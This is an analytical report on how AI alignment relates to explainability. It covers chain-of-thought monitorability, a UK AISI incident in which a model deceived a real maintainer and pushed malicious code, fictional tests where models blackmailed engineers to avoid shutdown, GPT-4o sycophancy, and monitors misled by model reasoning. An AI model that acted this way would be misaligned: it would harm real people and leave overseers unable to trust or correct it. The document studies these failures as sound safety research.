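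In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without artificial hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models also often reach correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid reasoning, and do so more often as the problems get harder.

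OpenAI's researchers argue that someone looking for misbehaviour doesn't need the model's reasoning to be completely faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "monitorable" if a reader can use it to predict the property of the model's behaviour they care about. Suppose a model does a long multiplication and doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

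They also show why a simple count of acknowledged hints can be unfair. Let p₀ be the share of attempts in which a model gives the hinted answer without seeing the hint, and p₁ the share when it does see it. The effect of the hint is p₁ − p₀. If p₀ is 0.2 and p₁ is 0.8, then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75.

Only about three-quarters of the hinted answers are due to the hint. The model would have given the rest anyway, so it would be odd to call its reasoning unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. Chance can also make a hint look influential. With 30 attempts with the hint and 30 without, about half of the hints that do nothing will appear to have some effect. Guan and colleagues now use some of the attempts to decide whether a hint matters and the rest to measure whether the reasoning reveals it. When they used the same attempts for both, monitorability falsely appeared to fall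 during one training run.

By this more relaxed standard, written reasoning did quite well in 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", that reading the reasoning worked far better than watching only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning revealed more. A monitor can therefore get useful evidence about alignment from an incomplete explanation. This makes the two problems slightly more distinct, because the monitor only has to detect whether the model is, for example, cheating on a test, and can ignore most of how it got there.

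Hint experiments may understate how much a model's written reasoning reveals. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark by Wang and colleagues in which reasoning revealed less when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the intermediate steps. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, but it would have much more trouble carrying out a complicated plan without writing some of it down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites research by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning.

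That reassurance depends on how much a model can do without written reasoning, and the amount is growing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI also reported that the model can complete many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of its past models, though still legible and informative. These are mostly the developers' own measurements, on tests that outsiders can't easily repeat, so they don't show which company's models are more transparent, but developers have little reason to exaggerate this problem.

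### From finding a fault to correcting it

Training a model on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced this misbehaviour to internal features associated with personas, or characters the model can adopt. Minder and colleagues summarise the result as showing that these features can control the misbehaviour.

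This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, and it connects explanation with correction more directly than an audit does. If a feature controls a behaviour, developers can intervene on it, but they would still need to know what else the feature does. Turning down the feature in the replicated auditing model, for instance, might affect the model's answers about chemistry as well as its film recommendations. Here too, researchers produced the fault by narrow training, so the same method may not work on a fault with more scattered causes.

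Training against what an explanation reveals can remove the evidence and leave the behaviour. Something similar can happen when developers train against a test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct misbehavior that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. In fictional scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried replies that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and finally quite different conversations, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

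| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations achieved the same result as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on test-like cases helped much less there, and Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from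 its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. For the advice conversations, Claude compared each draft reply with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and rewrote the reply to fit. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The evidence is good, but the rewriting probably changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice.

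The developers gave the *model* an account of good behaviour, and afterwards they could not see its workings any better than before. They say they lack complete mechanistic explanations for several of their findings. The experiment is therefore not proof that explainability improves alignment. In that respect it supports practical independence, because alignment improved without progress on explaining the model's internal steps.

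Kutasov and colleagues did use a different kind of explanation to guide their work. They considered three possible reasons for the blackmail: the safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have left a gap. They settled mainly on the gap. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats, while in the tests the model acted by itself with tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about how AI systems behave from ordinary text, including science fiction.

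They tested this by changing the AI's name in one scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI wasn't called Claude, as one would expect if the safety training was tied to the Claude character. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, few of which involved blackmail. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

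So explaining what the model's behaviour responded to, and how training had produced that behaviour, seems to have helped the developers choose a remedy. But they tried a great many sets of training data and report no comparison with a team that lacked the explanation, so they might have found the same remedy by trial and error.

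## How real failures were found, explained and corrected

Auditors in the planted-fault experiments knew there was a fault to find. In ordinary use, someone must first notice that a system has failed, and that person often cannot explain or repair the failure. For real failures, it therefore matters how people found the fault, what kind of explanation they gave, and whether the correction depended on that explanation.

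### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals buy software to choose patients with complicated needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely sold risk score, which did not use race, using the records of nearly 50,000 Black and White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

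The researchers worked outside the company that made the score. They had the records used to calculate it, the scores themselves, and data on what later happened to the patients. They did not need to follow the steps that turned the records into scores.

The gap arose because the software had learned to predict medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A score that predicted their costs accurately could therefore understate how ill they were. If the score had instead predicted costs less accurately for Black patients, the company might have needed better data about them.

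This explanation suggested fixing the problem by changing what the software predicted. The researchers worked with the company on its national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. Under the original score, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

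So the correction depended on an explanation, but only of what training rewarded and how the result differed from illness. Reading the weights would have added little, because a fully transparent formula for predicting cost would have had the same fault. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, found their asthma rule by reading the model.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with nearly everything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and gave its fullest explanation on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

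The update combined several changes to training, including an extra reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. People often like an answer that agrees with them, so clicks are a poor proxy for helpfulness. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations might have made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI did not identify anything inside the network that produced the flattery or publish a comparison that separated the effect of each change.

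The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the formal checks before release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trials measured much the same kind of approval as the clicks that had helped to cause the problem, so it is not surprising that they missed it.

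OpenAI could withdraw the new version without knowing why it flattered people, because it had a previous version that they preferred. The explanation was more useful for deciding what to do next time. OpenAI said it would test for flattery before future releases and treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. Restoring an old version is a good remedy when there is one, but it can't fix a fault that every earlier version shares.

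### An attack during a safety test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests what new models can do. In July 2026 it was giving several models a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and the institute contained the incident within roughly an hour, according to its *Incident Report*.

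In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the challenge. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and deceived its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

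The obvious explanation to check was that Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. It had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the model understood that its actions were real. If the model had only been misinformed, correct information should have stopped it.

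*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses the record of its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue on a simulated internet, so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

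With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued to attack or prepare to attack in all 25 attempts. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 attempts.

This evidence rules out the simple version of the honest-mistake explanation. Information about who would be hurt changed what the model said but made no visible difference to what it did, while an outright prohibition usually stopped it. It is harder to tell what the model believed, because its answers and its attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary. When the researchers questioned it after each step, it became more likely over the course of the task to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence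 did not support this. A thought log of the kind Chalmers wants might therefore have recorded the correct judgement at the start and the convenient one later.

The model's arguments for the convenient judgement were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was 2026. In another, it reasoned that the designers of an exercise would never target an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. The model had assumed that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

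Poor reasoning alone would presumably also produce some bad arguments that the maintainer was real, but the researchers saw no clearly invalid ones. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them well either. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

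They also suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues suspected something similar about earlier Claude models, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. Most of the other models in the replays showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

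Anthropic's separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found that in nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement can be made without knowing what the model believed about the maintainer, because the model had made up the identities itself. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they differ on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models realise they are being tested.

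The institute's second experiment shows why this is hard to settle. The institute tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios in which they could attack somebody outside the task, and examined the written reasoning of those that did not attack.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the final stage of an attack | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
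| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have an attack rate of zero. But if GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked impractical, a more capable model with the same attitude might attack, and the next two OpenAI models did attack more often. The rates alone gave no reason to treat Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 differently, so this is a clear case of an explanation adding something to a behavioural test.

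These results don't establish that Opus 5.5 is the safer model, because the newer Claude models often suspected that the scenarios were alignment tests, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real.

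All of this relies heavily on what models wrote. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify written reasoning, but say they could not have understood the incident at all without it. Their most striking result depends less on that reasoning, because it compares how the model acted when it was given different information, and it would hold even if all the reasoning were unfaithful.

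Written reasoning can also hide a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. In these cases, the models had at least been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of these incidents, involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation will repeat any mistakes in that account.

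Without waiting for an explanation of the failure, the institute began adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Containment took about an hour, and the explanation came out nearly three months later. The explanation showed that telling the model clearly that the people it might affect are real would not have been enough to prevent the failure. It also gives developers a reason to look at what their training rewards on long tasks, though nobody has yet shown that changing those rewards would remove the fault.

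### Low risk without evidence of alignment

A company may also have to argue, before anything has gone badly wrong, that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) set out such an argument for models including Mythos 5. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anybody noticing. A later claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment running through its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

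In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

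To see how someone can accept the conclusion while doubting so much of the evidence, it helps to split the risk in two:

P(catastrophe from misalignment) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned).

Suppose, for illustration, that a current model, if misaligned, would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Then the risk is at most 0.1% even if the model is certainly misaligned, so nobody has to explain what it is aiming at to establish that limit. Now suppose a later model, if misaligned, would have a 1 in 10 chance. To keep the risk at 0.1%, its developers would need to be 99% sure that it was not misaligned.

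Anthropic gives four grounds for doubting that its new models have hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained the new models, and its alignment assessment of them. The report rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground and "very unlikely" overall. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This would weaken the assessment of the new models, as well as the experience with earlier models to the extent that it came from similar tests.

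The argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models had done so well on the company's best task-based tests in this area that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

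The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They judged whether the report's argument held up and did not study the models themselves. Even so, their conclusion is a problem for the view that behavioural tests already settle whether leading models are aligned. It is equally a problem for the view that explanation settles this, because Anthropic could draw on its own knowledge of its models and still did not persuade them.

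### Failures that nobody noticed

Known cases are a reasonable guide to how people use explanations once they suspect a fault. They provide very little evidence of how many faults go unsuspected, because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Obermeyer and colleagues needed both scores and health records, a combination few outsiders have. GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that users complained within days, but a milder version might have pleased them and passed every test. Mythos 5 set off a security alarm, but a model that did something unwanted without sending unusual data anywhere would not have.

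Developers have started to search old transcripts for incidents they missed. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The scan missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. One of them contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million this flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The UK institute had scanned around 40,000 of its own old transcripts by August, according to iTnews.

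The larger search is reassuring about incidents like the four already known, but it covered access to the internet, so it would not have found, for example, a model that quietly did poor work on safety research. In the second stage, a Claude model read transcripts that other Claude models had written. If one of those models argued plausibly that its targets were simulated, the reviewer might have believed it.

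## How researchers, companies and laws divide the work

Anthropic has a team for each problem, but both teams had a part in investigating the four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems. The Alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, features the report on the incidents, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the same report as an example of the interpretability team's recent work.

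Team names and the headings of laws make it easy to see where institutions separate work on alignment from work on explainability, but this separation doesn't settle whether the two problems differ in nature. Institutions may divide the work for convenience, for historical reasons, or because they have an obligation to particular people. Similarly, hospitals have separate departments for radiology and surgery because the two jobs take different skills and equipment, even when both departments are dealing with the same tumour.

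### Where surveys put explanation

In *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat interpretability as both an aim and a method of alignment research. It is one of their four aims, along with robustness, controllability and ethicality. They divide alignment work into a forward part, which trains systems to behave as people intend, and a backward part, which gathers evidence about whether the training worked and governs the systems accordingly. Interpretability belongs mainly to the backward part, alongside safety tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Findings from this part inform the next round of training. Ji and colleagues don't want to rely on behavioural tests alone, because a dishonest or deceptively aligned system might pass them.

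They describe the four aims as characteristics that an aligned system should have, but also as "intermediate objectives in service of alignment". These descriptions don't fit together well. If every aligned system has to be interpretable, AlphaFold was not fully aligned in 2021. If interpretability is only a means, AlphaFold could have been aligned all along, even though people lacked one way of confirming it. Alignment and interpretability can be logically independent only on the second reading, so an author who treats interpretability as part of alignment may or may not think the two are independent.

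*Large Language Model Alignment* is more definite. It lists interpretability beside outer and inner alignment, describing it as "not directly targeted at alignment" but useful for both, for instance in finding out when a model has taken an unexpected shortcut. It divides interpretability into transparency, which means tracing the internal states that lead to a decision, and explainability, which means giving people reasons they can follow, such as which symptoms and lab results led to a diagnosis. The survey places transparency closer to alignment, partly because its tools can reveal how a model changes during training. That seems right for a language model that might have a hidden goal, but it is less convincing for the pneumonia project, where a rule that any doctor could read exposed the dangerous prediction about asthma.

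*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), an older research agenda, divides the work differently. It sets out 29 research directions, grouped partly by what people need when they delegate tasks to AI systems: comprehension, instruction and control. Transparency and explainability come first, under comprehension. Preference learning, a central topic in alignment, comes under instruction, and methods for shutting a system down come under control. This separates explanation from much of alignment but treats both as parts of delegation, as LaCroix later did in his own account.

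Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, list four problems: robustness, monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering systems) and systemic safety. They discuss faithful explanation under monitoring, where they complain that language models write fluent explanations that are entirely made up and that change when someone asks again.

Hendrycks and colleagues classify the search for hidden functions in an AI system as monitoring. One of their examples is a face-recognition system that controls the entrance to a building and works properly, except that an attacker has taught it to admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Ji and colleagues would presumably call this search assurance, which makes it part of alignment, but an engineer looking for the fault would do the same work under either heading.

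*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also puts the interpretation of AI outputs under monitoring, as part of its second hard problem, which covers safety and robustness. It names alignment as another approach to that second problem, but discusses it separately as the third. None of these schemes is wrong, because each was meant as a workable list of topics, and listing two topics separately doesn't imply that anyone could finish one and ignore the other.

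The differences are partly historical. Critch and Krueger observe that people don't often count fairness, accountability and transparency as safety problems, since many of these problems pose no direct physical danger. Explanations for people affected by a decision have therefore often belonged to AI ethics, while alignment researchers worried more about future systems that might escape control. Ji and colleagues contrast their own four aims with FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), a set of principles from AI ethics, and say that theirs take the standpoint of a system's governors and designers. It isn't surprising that different researchers took up the explanations that designers and loan applicants want, since the two groups want different ones.

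To measure how separately the two groups of researchers work, one would have to count how often people who study explanations for loan applicants cite, or write papers with, people who study deceptive alignment. Lists of topics can't show this, and individual papers by mixed teams show only that some researchers collaborate across the groups.

### Two interpretability teams that changed direction

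On paper, Anthropic assigns explanation and alignment to separate teams. It says its interpretability team studies how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety" and looks for problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is really doing. The alignment team trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, tests whether it stays that way, and works on the character Claude presents to users.

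The published work is more mixed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. The tool starts from two copies of the model. One turns the numbers recording the activity into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The paper appeared on the interpretability team's site, and its 20 authors include Lindsey; Samuel Marks, who led the original auditing game; and Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper on inner alignment.

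Interpretability research has also crossed into alignment. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons, without extra training, could help with safety work. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. They also helped show that most "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the model's answers could have thought the training had worked.

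In December 2026, Lindsey said the interpretability team had changed its priorities over the previous year. It used to work mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses more on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less revealing, since Claude Mythos 5.2, like GPT-6 Astra, is much better than earlier models at solving problems without it. Another is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

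Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they have stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They recommend starting from a goal that matters for safety and then choosing a "proxy task", which researchers can measure on today's models as evidence of progress towards that goal. If the goal is to catch models with hidden aims, the task might be to find an aim that colleagues have planted in a model.

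They learned this partly from their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured success largely by how accurately the tool rebuilt a model's activity. The accuracy improved, but they couldn't tell what an improvement meant for anything they cared about. When they tried the tool on definite tasks, it often did worse than they expected, though it was still good at turning up things nobody had thought to look for. (A proxy task can mislead people too. Their own example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now".)

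Nanda and colleagues say that their new approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that they don't particularly care what their team is called. They advise trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. For instance, when a Gemini model resisted being shut down, they read its written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and confirmed this by making the instructions clearer. So a team named for interpretability answered a question about alignment using methods that many people would call testing.

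Interpretability researchers at both companies, then, increasingly work on problems chosen out of concern about misaligned behaviour. This weakens the institutional separation between alignment and explainability. It also shows that these researchers expect explanation to help with alignment, but that is an informed opinion about whether the two problems are independent in practice, not a research finding.

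The change makes the two problems look more distinct in another way. A team that mainly wants a safe model can stop explaining it after finding and repairing a dangerous fault, or skip the explanation if another method works, while a team that wanted a complete explanation would keep going. Teams can bring their work closer to alignment only by leaving part of the explainability problem unsolved.

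### Whether interpretability is a good route to safety

*Interpretability as Alignment*, a 2025 position paper, argues for a closer connection, in which developers treat interpretability as a design principle for alignment rather than a diagnostic tool to bring in afterwards. It argues that explainers such as LIME report only correlations, whereas mechanistic methods can show what caused a failure, including deceptive reasoning that red teaming and training on human feedback might miss. The paper acknowledges that these methods are hard to scale and that a network's concepts may not match human ones. Despite its title, it mostly argues that interpretability is a very good means to alignment, so the two remain distinct.

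Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disagrees about the means. In a 2023 forum post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he reviews the ways people expect interpretability to reduce risk and finds most of them weak. He thinks that auditing a model for deception by examining its internals is out of reach, and that preventing deception looks more workable. He also worries that interpretability attracts too many of the people who want to work on safety.

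Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of effort have produced little of practical use. They doubt that anyone could compress the workings of an enormous model into an account a person could follow, and would rather study the broad patterns of activity that represent a concept across many neurons. Studying those patterns is still interpretability in Chalmers's sense. They object to building explanations up from the smallest parts, so they could accept that aligning AI systems requires explaining them.

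The same doubts seem to have shaped *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 list of safety problems. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, apparently Hendrycks, writes that he left interpretability out because he was sceptical of the mechanistic kind. On that account, the omission reflected a prediction about which research would succeed. Someone who read only the list might instead conclude that it omits interpretability because interpretability by its nature has little to do with safety.

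According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead. Others think the new approach gives up too much. A commenter on the 2025 post objects that important discoveries seldom come from people who begin by working out how their research will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working that way. The commenter also thinks much of the field no longer even aims to solve misalignment. Another replies that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially.

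*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers have to compete with methods that never look inside a model, the work that survives will be whatever performs best in the comparison, which may not be the work that produces understanding. It criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of a model's activity led to a given description, and because the tool might invent the thoughts people are using it to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so they check their audit findings with independent methods. They also report that the descriptions become more informative during training.

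Both sides of this debate assume that understanding a model is different from making it safe. They disagree about how much understanding contributes to safety, and what trade-offs that involves.

### What European law requires

Laws divide the work by who owes a duty to whom. The European Union has the most developed rules on both problems, in its data protection law (the GDPR) and the AI Act of 2024.

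The clearest duty to explain is in the GDPR, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but a counterfactual explanation, which says how far different data would have led to a different result, could. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

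Like the American notice rule, the ruling requires an explanation to be true, because it must cover the principles actually applied, but doesn't require the score to be sensible.

The AI Act adds two duties to explain "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that are powerful enough to pose "systemic risks".

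| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The company that uses a person's data | Explain the logic of certain automated decisions to that person | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | Make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output | August 2026 in the Act as passed |
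| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that makes the decision | Explain the system's role, and the main elements of the decision, to a person it seriously affects | August 2026 in the Act as passed |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Providers may therefore not have to comply with Article 13 yet.

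The Act's preamble lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of these models, though Article 55 itself doesn't mention alignment. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply. It lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess. The duty protects the public in general, and a provider could meet it without explaining a single answer to a user. By contrast, a bank has to explain its refusals even if there is no risk of losing control of its scoring formula.

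Vredenburgh's argument seems the best reason for keeping the duties separate. If Vredenburgh is right, people would still be entitled to explanations even if every lender's software did exactly what the lender wanted. But the argument concerns what institutions owe people. It doesn't show that engineers can align a system without understanding it, and a legislature could merge or repeal the duties without changing how any network works.

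Even within these laws, explanation is sometimes a means of controlling a system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and override it, so they need some of the information that Article 13 requires the provider to supply. The code of practice also lists transparency of written reasoning as an example of a safety measure for general-purpose models. A provider that adopts this measure would be explaining its model to its own staff to meet a duty it owes to everyone else under the Act.
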